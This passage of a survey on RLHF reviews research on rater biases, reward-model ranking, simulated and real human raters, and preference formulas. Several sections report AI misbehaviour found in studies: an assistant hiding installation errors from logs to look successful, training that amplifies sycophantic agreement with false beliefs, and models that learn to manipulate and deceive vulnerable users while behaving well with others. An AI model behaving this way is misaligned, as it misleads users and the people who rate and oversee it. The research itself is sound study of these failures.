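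The Borda count does not always follow the majority either. Suppose raters compare three answers two at a time, and 60% of them rank the answers A, B, C, while 40% rank them B, C, A. A gets 60% of the votes against each of the others, so its Borda count is 0.6. B gets 40% against A but 100% against C, so its Borda count is 0.7. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes puts B about 0.3 above A, although a majority prefers A. A might also have the higher average utility, for example if the majority cares far more about getting it than the minority cares about avoiding it.

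This gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% falsely voted for C over B, B's Borda count would fall to 0.4 and A would win. Such manipulation is a well-known weakness of the Borda count in voting theory. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) repeats Dai and Fleisig's caution against taking the comparison with elections too far, because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce a vast range of answers and changes as the developer collects more votes.

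In their survey, Raheja and Pochhi report that a developer who wants to sort raters into types and treat each type separately cannot identify the types from pairwise votes, and needs rankings of at least three answers. They credit this result to Qin and colleagues. An example with anonymous votes shows why. In one population, half the raters rank the answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. In another, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. The vote on every pair is evenly split in both populations, yet the natural compromise is B in the first and A in the second. In this example, recording which votes came from the same rater would be enough to tell the populations apart.

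Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer, where a wide range is a sign of hidden context. They tested it on a public Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of tests with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round an assistant's safety training. An ordinary model trained only on the harmlessness judgments did so in 4%.

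The best of the new models scored each answer by the bottom of its range of scores, which is itself a decision about whose objections should count. It reduced the figure for the mixed data to 13%, and it picked the more helpful answer 66% of the time, against 68% for the ordinary model.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

With hidden context, the learning algorithm lacks something that influenced the raters. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study the reverse case, in which the raters lack information that the system has. In their example, an assistant installs software. When an installation fails, the assistant can leave the error message in the log or redirect it to hide it from the rater.

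Lang and colleagues assume that the rater forms a belief about what happened from what she can see, then uses that belief to choose by the Boltzmann formula. Suppose a successful installation is worth 5 points and a failed one 0. If she sees an error message in the log, she knows the installation failed and values it at 0. If she sees no errors and thinks such logs mean success 80% of the time, she values the installation at 4. Hiding the error from a failed installation therefore raises the apparent reward from 0 to 4, while the real reward stays at 0.

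"When Your AIs Deceive You" (Lang et al., 2024) proves that ordinary RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy that looks best to the rater on average, provided that the same events always look the same to the rater. If this policy is worse than the truly best one, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. In deceptive inflation, the system makes its results look better than they are, for example by hiding errors. In overjustification, it accepts a worse result to make a good impression, for example by filling a log with needless detail so that the rater can see that everything worked. The term "deceptive" does not imply intention here, since training rewards the behaviour whether or not the system represents it as a deception.

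The rater in this model makes no unusual mistakes. She weighs the possibilities and votes for what she thinks is better, which Lang and colleagues call an optimistic assumption. She is judging the log, and the error is to treat her vote as a judgement of the events.

A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues show that the votes would then be enough to find the best policy in some cases, but that in others the remaining ambiguity could still lead to arbitrarily bad results. The beliefs are also hard to measure, because a rater's trust in a clean log depends on what she thinks the assistant is likely to do.

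### How training enlarges a small bias

A barely visible bias in the votes can have a large effect on the trained system. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse requests in which the user expresses a false belief. They divide the answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

RLHF reweights the reference policy's answers by exp(r/τ), where τ is again the weight of the drift penalty. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when

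average of exp(r/τ) over agreeing answers > average of exp(r/τ) over correcting answers

where both averages weight answers by how often the reference policy gives them.

Suppose the reference policy agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, and raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one in 55% of comparisons. Under Bradley-Terry, agreeing answers get a reward 0.2 higher than correcting ones. With τ = 1, training raises the rate of agreement to 23%. With τ = 0.1 it reaches 65%, and with τ = 0.05 it reaches 93%. The raters' bias is the same each time, but a smaller τ lets the policy move further toward the answers they favour. If the reference policy almost never agreed with the false belief, training with a large τ would raise the rate only slightly.

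When training is gentle, sycophancy increases if and only if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrective ones. Under strong training, the highest rewards matter most, so a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if corrective answers have the higher average.

Shapira and colleagues also show that, if Bradley-Terry describes the raters correctly, agreeing answers get the higher average reward exactly when the log odds in their favour, averaged over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer, are above zero. Agreeing answers can therefore win most of the votes and still get the lower average reward. For example, if they get 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten and 1% in the tenth, where the correction is outstanding, they win 54% of the votes overall, but their average log odds are −0.09, so gentle training would reduce sycophancy.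 If Bradley-Terry is wrong about the raters, whether sycophancy rises or falls can still be predicted from the votes when their average bias is large compared with the model's error.

To see how often real reward models have this fault, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken view to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

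They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This tests the mechanism well, but the researchers scored agreeing and correcting answers that they had instructed a model to write. The theorems also assume unlimited votes and perfect training.

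The results do not explain why raters favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers, because that person may share the mistake. They also derive the smallest change to training that would stop the increase, which is to subtract a fixed penalty from agreeing answers. In the example with 55% of the votes, the penalty would be 0.2, equal to the lead that the bias created. The method needs a program that reliably detects agreement with a false belief, and the policy might learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

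### Is it enough to rank answers correctly?

The main defence of Bradley-Terry is that it doesn't have to describe raters accurately. A reward model may only need to rank answers correctly, which Sun and colleagues call order consistency. If so, the logistic curve could be quite wrong as long as better answers still got higher scores.

Some of the theorems support this defence. Skalse and Abate showed that the Boltzmann model gives the right optimal policies for anyone who takes the best action most often, whatever the exact percentages. Similarly, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under very mild conditions, a reward model trained on pooled votes ranks answers by their average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer independently. The variation need not follow the Gumbel curve behind the Boltzmann formula, so the defence deals well with the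 objection that real mistakes have a different distribution.

Whether a correct order is enough depends on how the developer uses the scores. Shapira and colleagues show that only the order matters when a system writes several answers and returns the one with the highest score. RLHF training also uses the gaps between scores. For example, if the reference policy gives three answers equally often and τ = 1, scores of 0, 1 and 2 produce a trained policy that gives the best answer 67% of the time. With scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, it does so only 37% of the time. The gaps are also needed to tell whether a policy that always gives the middle answer is better than one that alternates between the best and the worst. This is why Skalse and Abate's stricter standard, which requires whole policies to be ranked correctly, is much harder to meet.

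The defence does not help when the ranking is wrong. Raters who judge the installation log rank a hidden failure above a visible one, and changing the logistic curve would not reverse that. In the example where 40% of raters lose 5 points, the reward model ranks A first although B is better on average. A developer could defend that ranking by saying that the majority should decide, but this would not defend the reward model's ranking in the example with three answers, which goes against the majority.

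Sycophancy is also a ranking failure. If a reward model scored every answer that corrects the user above every answer that agrees, neither RLHF training nor picking the highest-scoring answer could make agreement more common. On the 30–40% of questions where agreeing answers had the higher average score, the reward models must have ranked at least some agreeing answers above a correcting one.

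## Simulations with artificial people whose biases are known

Researchers can use simulated people to measure how much damage a typical mistake about people does, which worst-case proofs don't show. They write a program that pursues a reward they have chosen, but with a bias they have also chosen, such as caring too little about the future. A learning algorithm observes the program's choices and infers a reward, which the researchers compare with the one they chose.

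*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives two reasons for not using real people. Researchers can't assign someone a bias, because everyone already has a mixture of them, including some nobody has discovered. They also can't check the inferred reward, because they don't know the person's true one, and a bias may distort what the person says about it. A simulation avoids both problems, but it can only show how far an algorithm goes wrong if people have a certain bias, not whether they have it.

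To create biases, Chan and colleagues alter the Bellman equation, the standard rule for planning ahead:

V(situation) = the highest, over all actions, of the average of [reward now + γ × V(next situation)]

Here V is the value of being in a situation and γ is the discount factor. Lowering γ makes the simulated person short-sighted. Changing the probabilities used in the average can make her optimistic or give her a false sense of control, and replacing "the highest" with a Boltzmann average makes her unreliable.

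### Can a small mistake about people ruin the inferred reward?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in a model of human behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward, but that under certain conditions the reward error is at most proportional to the model error.

Their negative theorem applies to tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as turning a dial. For any assumed human model and any recorded data, some possible person behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but has a true reward whose squared distance from the inferred one is more than half of the largest possible.

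Suppose a woman who likes quiet music sets the volume on a dial, but greatly overvalues one narrow range at the loud end. She almost never chooses a setting in that range, so a model that leaves out this quirk predicts her behaviour very well. But if the only recorded choice falls inside the range, a developer using that model concludes that she likes loud music. Hong and colleagues construct such quirks around whatever data the developer has, and they consider such a case unlikely in practice.

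Their positive theorem limits the average error:

average of (inferred θ − true θ)² ≤ (2/c) × D

where θ stands for the numbers that define the reward. D measures how much the model's predictions differ from the person's real behaviour, averaged over the situations she gets into (it is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities). The constant c is larger when her behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. Halving D therefore halves the limit on the error.

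The theorem has two main conditions. The data must be sufficient to identify a single reward, and an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises must not become attractive again as θ rises further. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better must not make her prefer vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple case that violates this plausible second condition, a small grid in which moving up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

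Both theorems can be true because the woman with the volume dial violates the second condition. The negative theorem also concerns the worst possible person for one set of data, while the positive theorem concerns the average over all the data a person might produce.

The positive theorem is compatible with the proof that a slightly wrong discount factor can make the inferred reward useless, because Hong and colleagues assume away the ambiguity that the proof relied on. In that proof, the data could not rule out strange rewards like the one in the bakery example. The theorem's limit on D for a wrong discount factor is still loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 in the model and 0.97 in reality, it allows D to reach 500. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem that ordinary mistakes do limited harm.

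In one set of experiments, a simulated person crosses a grid with lava on it towards a goal worth 3 points, a value the algorithm has to infer. 30% of her moves go astray, and she can settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1 point. If she is short-sighted, she settles for the waypoint too readily, which makes the goal look less valuable than it is. She is too willing to head for the goal if she underestimates how often moves go astray. In all three grids, the error in the inferred reward grew with D, but less than proportionally. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where the algorithm had to infer the position of the landing pad from players who misjudged the engines or were still learning.

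They also collected landings from ten real people, who tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then changed the assumed human model step by step from a near-perfect player to the imitation. The error in the inferred position fell steadily as the model improved. This is encouraging, but the algorithm had only one number to infer. Every step also moved the model directly towards the right answer, and developers who improve a model of people don't know which direction that is.

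### People who teach

Milli and Dragan (2019) found in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that a model of human behaviour can predict people better and still lead to worse inferences about what they want. They studied people who know that a robot is learning from them. A literal person just pursues her goal, while a pedagogic person chooses actions to show the robot what the goal is.

In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement equally often, but a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If it isn't allowed, both take the pavement. Suppose the robot starts out considering both possibilities equally likely and sees her take the pavement. A robot that assumes she is literal concludes there is a 67% chance that the grass is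 forbidden. A robot that assumes she is pedagogic is certain that the grass is forbidden, and may be wrong if she is in fact literal.

Milli and Dragan proved that one of the two possible mistakes is safer. Let U be how well the person and the robot do together. Then

U(teaching person, robot expecting teaching) ≥ U(teaching person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, robot expecting teaching)

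The first and last inequalities hold because each robot is the best possible response to the person it expects. The middle one holds because a person who teaches a literal robot does at least as well as one who doesn't try to teach it. A robot that takes a teacher literally therefore does at least as well as one that mistakes a literal person for a teacher.

They tested this on data from an earlier study in which 60 online workers crossed grids with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. In the literal condition, workers were paid only for their own points. In the other condition, they also earned the points of a learner who would watch them, and they tended to visit several safe colours and loop over safe tiles to show the learner which colours were safe.

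As predicted, expecting teaching from literal people did more harm than expecting literal behaviour from people who were teaching. But the robot that assumed people were literal did slightly better even with those who were teaching, though that difference was not statistically significant. The model of teaching was a leading one from cognitive science, fitted to these workers' behaviour, and it predicted their behaviour fairly well. Milli and Dragan suspect that it failed because people vary in how much they teach, and they found some support for this, but estimating how much each person was teaching did not help.

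A rater is also teaching if she votes against every warm answer to make an assistant less flattering. The Bradley-Terry model treats her votes as literal reports of which answers she prefers, and these results suggest that this is the safer default when a developer doesn't know what raters are trying to do.

### Options the person never considered

A robot can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A cheaper pack with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she considered both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

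Freedman and colleagues simulated people crossing four grids with lava. Each person demonstrated the best route she could think of, and the robot interpreted it using a wrong list of the routes available to her. The researchers measured regret, the points the robot lost compared with a robot that had the right list, so negative regret means the wrong list helped.

| Did the person consider the best route? | Robot's list of her options | Average regret |
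|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Missing some of her options and including others she didn't have | −0.001 |
| No | Too long | 0.228 |
| No | Missing some of her options and including others she didn't have | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the mistake often made no difference. The first two rows cancel out exactly because, as Freedman and colleagues proved, swapping the person's real list with the robot's turns a loss into an equal gain if she would choose the same route from either list.

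The last row is much worse because the person's choice can be the worst route on the robot's list. In one case, both of her options were long and crossed a lot of lava, and she took the slightly better one. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot inferred that she preferred long routes through lava. Such failures were rare. The worst of the 24 runs in this row had a regret of 24.7 and accounts for half of the average.

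Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a long list of options when in doubt, which makes the disasters in the last row less likely. But that would not have helped the shopper, since the robot's mistake was including a pack she never noticed. They also acknowledge that they mostly drew the lists at random, which is not how people overlook things. Their only more realistic case was a person who considered only routes that end at the goal, because that is what "goal" suggests to her. The robot did not account for this, and its regret was 0.67.

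### When irrationality helps

A person's bias can make her reward easier to infer if the algorithm models the bias correctly. Chan and colleagues tested this in 20 small random environments with 64 possible rewards. They gave the algorithm the correct model of each simulated person and measured how much probability it assigned to her true reward after up to 30 of her actions. For every bias except one based on loss aversion, at least one strength of the bias led to better inference than perfect rationality did.

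This happens because a rational person may behave identically under several rewards. In one of their driving examples, a rational driver merges and stays in her lane whether or not she likes speed. A short-sighted driver who likes speed makes the mistake of starting to overtake on the right, while one who doesn't stays in the lane, so the mistake reveals the driver's preference. Similarly, unreliable raters' votes can reveal how strongly they feel, as in the earlier example where 40% of raters stood to lose five points.

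Chan and colleagues chose the best strength of each bias after seeing the results, and many other strengths made inference worse. Real people may not have biases at the helpful strengths. One of the most helpful artificial people was labelled "illusion of control", but the setting made her treat events as more random than they were, which is the reverse of that bias.

The benefit also disappears if the algorithm has the wrong model of the person. When it treated a systematically biased person as merely unreliable, it could do worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its initial guess. Knowing the type of bias but not its exact strength was still better than assuming unreliability. This is a reason to find out which biases raters have, even if nobody can measure them precisely.

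### Three ways to repair the model

A developer can keep the Boltzmann formula and fit β to data. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) did this separately for demonstrations, comparisons and presses of a stop button. They gave simulated people four known rewards, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and chose the β that best explained the feedback. They then used this β to infer an unknown reward.

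Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose someone mistakenly picks an option worth one point less than the alternative. With β = 1, the formula gives this mistake a probability of 27% under the person's true reward, so the true reward remains plausible. With β = 5, the probability is only 0.7%, and the algorithm nearly rules out the true reward. The theorems showing that a uniformly wrong β is harmless assume unlimited data, but Ghosal and colleagues inferred rewards from five pieces of feedback.

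Fitting β also helped with some people who don't follow the Boltzmann formula at all. For people who were both short-sighted and fixated on extreme rewards, regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with the correct model of their biases, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than acting at random. But fitting β didn't help with optimists. When optimism was strong, no β made the formula resemble their behaviour, and every reward explained that behaviour about equally badly.

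β also affects which kind of feedback is worth asking for. A demonstration can reveal more than a comparison because the person has more options, but an unreliable person is then more likely to pick one that reveals little. In the simulations, comparisons were more informative when people were unreliable and demonstrations when they were reliable.

Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven real people on coloured grids with assigned rewards. Demonstrations were deliberately difficult, because the marker moved six times a second and kept sliding if the player did nothing. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and helped most when the algorithm chose which feedback to request (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people were nearly perfect. They had unlimited time and could see how long each route spent on each colour, so these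 comparisons were much easier than judging two chatbot answers. Seven people is a small sample, and repeated trials from one person are not independent.

Ghosal and colleagues used known rewards for simplicity, and point out that a developer could instead fit β to feedback on an unknown reward by averaging over the rewards considered possible. But β is a single number and could not capture a bias such as strong optimism. A more ambitious approach is to learn people's biases from their behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a model to imitate how a person plans, without specifying which bias to look for. This could produce better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. However, the learned planner had to be differentiable, so that a training algorithm could adjust it gradually, and replacing an exact planner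 with a differentiable one reduced accuracy far more than learning the bias improved it. They recommend combining data with what is already known about human biases. Better planners might reduce this loss of accuracy, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem means that some assumption about people would still be necessary.

The most recent of the three repairs relies on a language model to recognise biased votes. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have the model estimate the probability D that a vote reflects a cognitive bias, and then set

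β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (t − D)))

In the larger experiment, k was 30 and the threshold t was 0.4. A vote with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, while a vote with D = 0.5 gets 0.05 and has little influence.

The experiments used questions from two existing collections for testing language models, one with 205 questions and the other with about 30,000. Many resemble well-known psychology problems in which people tend to give a particular wrong answer. Horter and colleagues simulated the votes instead of collecting them from raters, with three votes for the biased answer to every one for the correct answer. On the larger collection, the language model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training. Ordinary training on the simulated votes with β = 1 reduced this to 1.8%, while training with the altered β raised it to 67.6%.

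The improvement depends on treating votes for the two answers differently. In the letter example, suppose the language model detects the wrong company name and assigns β = 0.05 to the 731 votes for B and 0.95 to the 269 votes for A. A reward model fitted to these votes would score A about 2.6 points above B. If all 1,000 votes got the same low β, B would still score higher. Horter and colleagues tried something similar on the smaller collection by judging only whether a question was likely to provoke bias, which worked no better than ordinary training.

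The language model's judgement therefore overrides the majority vote, so the method works only as well as the model can recognise bias. Compared with ordinary training, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the model recognised with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four types where it did little better than guess. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism. The method is easiest to defend when questions have a correct answer, as those in their study did, and harder to defend when a rater simply likes warmth. It has not been tested on votes from real raters, who may not make the mistakes that the model is used to detect.

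### Training on simulated users' approval

A system can also influence the people who judge it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on approval from simulated users, equivalent to a thumbs-up. The settings were meant to resemble practical use. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when this earned approval.

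They did so even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This makes the problem hard to detect, since a reviewer who reads conversations with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable ones. It is also harder to repair than a wrong β, because feedback from the other 98% of users does not reveal the problem.

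The researchers decided how many simulated users were vulnerable and what would win their approval. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but it doesn't measure how many real users would reward manipulation with a thumbs-up.

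## Experiments with human raters

Simulated raters have only the biases that researchers give them, so only real people can show which assumptions about raters are false. Researchers often assign participants a goal, as Ghosal and colleagues did with their coloured grids. Participants learn a small game, including how many points each move earns, and then vote on recordings of it.

### Partial return and regret

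When raters compare clips of a robot or a game-playing program, the standard formula assumes that they judge each clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards collected during it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge a clip by its regret instead, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. The two models are

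partial return: P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = σ(R₁ − R₂)

regret: P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = σ(G₂ − G₁)

where σ is the logistic function, R is a clip's partial return and G is its regret. In a game without chance events,

G = V*(start) − [R + V*(end)]

where V* is the total reward that perfect play would collect from that position onwards.

Suppose a goal is 10 steps away and each step earns −1 point. One walker takes 3 steps towards the goal and another takes 3 steps away from it. Both earn −3, so the partial return model predicts that raters will split evenly between them. The best possible total from the start is −10. The first walker is now 7 steps away and can still finish with −3 − 7 = −10, so her regret is 0. The second is 13 steps away and can finish with −3 − 13 = −16 at best, so his regret is 6. The regret model predicts that 99.8% of raters will prefer the first walker,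 since σ(6) ≈ 0.998.

Partial return misses the difference because it doesn't account for where the walker ends up. It also depends on luck. A clip of someone buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, although buying the ticket was a bad decision. When chance is involved, the regret model compares the average result of each action with that of the best action, so whether the ticket wins doesn't affect the clip's regret.

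Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited votes based on regret are enough to recover a reward with the right optimal policies, and that votes based on partial return sometimes aren't. If a developer adds 2 points to every step in the walking example, each step earns 1 point instead of costing 1. Both clips gain 6 points, so the partial return model predicts the same votes as before. But a robot trained on the new reward would do best by never reaching the goal. Adding the same number to two chatbot answers was harmless, but here the robot's behaviour determines how many steps there are, and therefore how many points are added.

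To test the models on people, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers learned a delivery game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. Players gain 50 points for reaching the destination, lose 50 for hitting a sheep, and lose 1 or 2 for each move, depending on the road. The regret model predicted the workers' votes better than partial return did, and the rewards learned with it produced better driving.

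In later experiments with the same game, the regret model predicted about 69% of the votes in two control groups of nine or ten people, and the partial return model about 54%. This was despite these people having practised with a running score on the screen, which is the partial return. In a larger control group of 42 people, who compared clips with different starting positions, the figures were only 56% and 49%. Regret therefore describes these raters better than partial return does, but many of their votes don't fit it.

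The regret model also assumes that raters recognise good play. Knox and colleagues expect this to be less true of people with little expertise. A beginner watching a chess game may not know which player has come closer to the best moves.

A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines what happens if people choose by regret while the developer assumes partial return. In the walking example, training would then produce a score of 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. A robot that always takes the highest-scoring step would still reach the goal, so the mistake can be harmless. But the scores describe progress on one map. If someone built a wall across the direct route, the scores would wrongly penalise the detour.

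### Changing the raters instead of the formula

A developer can also keep the formula and try to make people fit it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this with the delivery game, each time randomly assigning people to a treated or control group.

One method was to show people each clip's partial return or regret while they voted, without telling them to use the number. Another was to train people beforehand, with practice pairs and corrections, to calculate one of the two quantities and vote by it. In a variant, people trained on the delivery game and then voted on a spaceship game with different rewards. The easiest method was to change the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial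 return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

The table gives the share of votes that each model predicted correctly, first in the control group and then in the group that the researchers tried to steer towards that model.

| Method | People per group | Partial return model | Regret model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
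| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the number had a large effect for both models. Training raised conformity to partial return by more than 20 points in both games, but raised conformity to regret by only 7 points in the delivery game and not at all in the new game. Changing the question moved votes about 10 points towards partial return and had no significant effect for regret.

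People in the control groups already voted more by regret, which left less room for improvement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people. They reported more trouble focusing than the partial return group, but their average was 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), which doesn't suggest exhaustion.

The effect of a new question is hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that send the vehicle to a random place, the question about decision-making lowered the share of votes that fitted the regret model from 65.9% to 61.2%, but the drop was not statistically significant. A third question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people count good and bad luck, but it made their votes significantly more likely under the regret model, which ignores luck.

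Most of these groups were very small. Each person gave about 50 votes, and the statistical tests compared individual votes, so similar habits among ten people could look like strong evidence. The researchers also removed many participants for failing a comprehension test or for ever preferring a clip that ended in hitting a sheep. They removed 33 of 60 people in the experiment on wording. In the training experiment, they removed nine of 19 people from each of the control and partial return groups, but only one of 11 from the regret group, so the groups may have differed in more than their training. The results also describe people who paid attention and understood the game, and a developer with less careful raters might get different ones.

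### Better measurement or manufactured agreement

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their methods don't change a person's goals, only how she expresses them in votes. If so, the methods are like rewording a survey question to make it clearer. But a developer could also raise agreement by telling people what to say.

Showing raters a number for each clip comes closest to manufacturing agreement, because the computer calculates that number from the true reward. A person who votes for the clip with the better number returns information the researchers already had. The researchers present this method as a proof of concept, since a developer who knew the true reward would not need raters.

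Training is harder to classify, because many of the people trained in the delivery game to vote by partial return followed that rule but only half accepted it. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 on average, while people trained to vote by regret rated their agreement with the regret rule at 6.3.

Because the researchers had assigned the goal, they could check whether votes that fitted the formula better also led to better rewards. Often they did, including when the researchers displayed the numbers. But in the delivery game, people trained on partial return gave votes that fitted the formula much better than the control group's, and the rewards learned from those votes led to worse driving. The researchers attribute this to the identifiability problem that Knox and colleagues had proved. In the spaceship game, training people on regret didn't improve the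 fit, but the learned rewards led to near-optimal play more often. A better fit alone therefore doesn't show that the reward has improved.

A developer of a chat assistant has no assigned goal to check the votes against. Suppose she tells raters to read all the names in a job application letter before judging the answers. More of them would notice the wrong company name and vote for answer A, and most would probably agree that the new vote better reflects what they want. If she told them to prefer short answers, their votes would also become more consistent, but the votes would reflect her taste. To tell the two cases apart, she would need evidence other than the votes, such as whether users were later glad of the advice.

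What she wants from raters also matters. If they stand in for the designers, as in Coyne's extension account, the training is meant to teach them the designers' rule, but the same training defeats the purpose of consulting them if they are supposed to speak for the public.

Raters may adjust their votes even without such training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people behaved differently when they believed their responses would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. This is evidence against assuming that raters simply report what they prefer.

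### What raters believe the system can do

The regret model assumes that raters imagine perfect behaviour after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that raters instead imagine the behaviour they expect from the system they are rating. Its formula is the regret model with perfect behaviour replaced by expected behaviour.

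Suppose a self-driving car is behind a slow lorry. Staying there is worth 0 points, overtaking and getting back into its lane is worth 10, and crashing is worth −10. A rater who thinks the car succeeds 90% of the time values overtaking at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 and votes for it. If the trained car succeeds only 40% of the time, overtaking is worth −2, and her vote trains it to attempt a manoeuvre it usually fails.

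Dandekar and colleagues proved a limit on the damage from one such misjudgement:

return after training ≥ best achievable return − δ / (1 − γ)

where δ is the size of her error about the value of an action and γ is the discount factor. The proof assumes that she votes without random error and that the system does exactly what the votes imply. With γ = 0.9, her error of 10 points could cost up to 100 points in total, though in this single decision it costs only 2. They extend the formula to several misjudgements by using only the largest δ. This looks too optimistic, because a rater can undervalue the best action and overvalue a worse one, and the two errors then add up.

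They also simulated a robot crossing a grid with a cliff. When the robot moved at random half the time, it scored −7.4 on average if the simulated rater knew this. It scored −8.5 if she assumed it had perfect control, because she then taught it to walk near the edge. The robot scored higher with a rater who knew how often it moved at random at three of the four levels of randomness. At the other level, where it moved at random 10% of the time, it scored 3.1 with a rater who assumed perfect control and 1.5 with one who knew the truth.

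The human study recruited 259 people online and analysed responses from 138, with 46 in each of three groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but one clip in each pair was faster and riskier than the other.

People who had seen the crash gave more cautious votes than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash was the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the person who saw good driving, which counts as a small effect. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

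The experiment shows that a short video can change votes on clips that have nothing wrong with them, but it is less clear that beliefs about the car were responsible. Participants' written comments suggest that the crash lowered their opinion of the car, but seeing a crash might also make people more careful about driving in general. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence, so the effect on less certain votes is unknown. Dandekar and colleagues did not train a car on the votes, so the evidence that such beliefs lead to worse systems comes from the theorem and the simulation.

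They recommend telling raters about a system's known limitations or periodically showing them its latest behaviour during training. In a chat protocol, a rater who knows that an assistant often gets names wrong might prefer an answer that tells the user to check them.

### Choice blindness in people

In 2005, the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. This failure to notice is called choice blindness. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment with chatbot answers.

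Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After some choices, a new page showed only the selected answer, and the participant was asked to justify choosing it. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, labelled as the participant's choice. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

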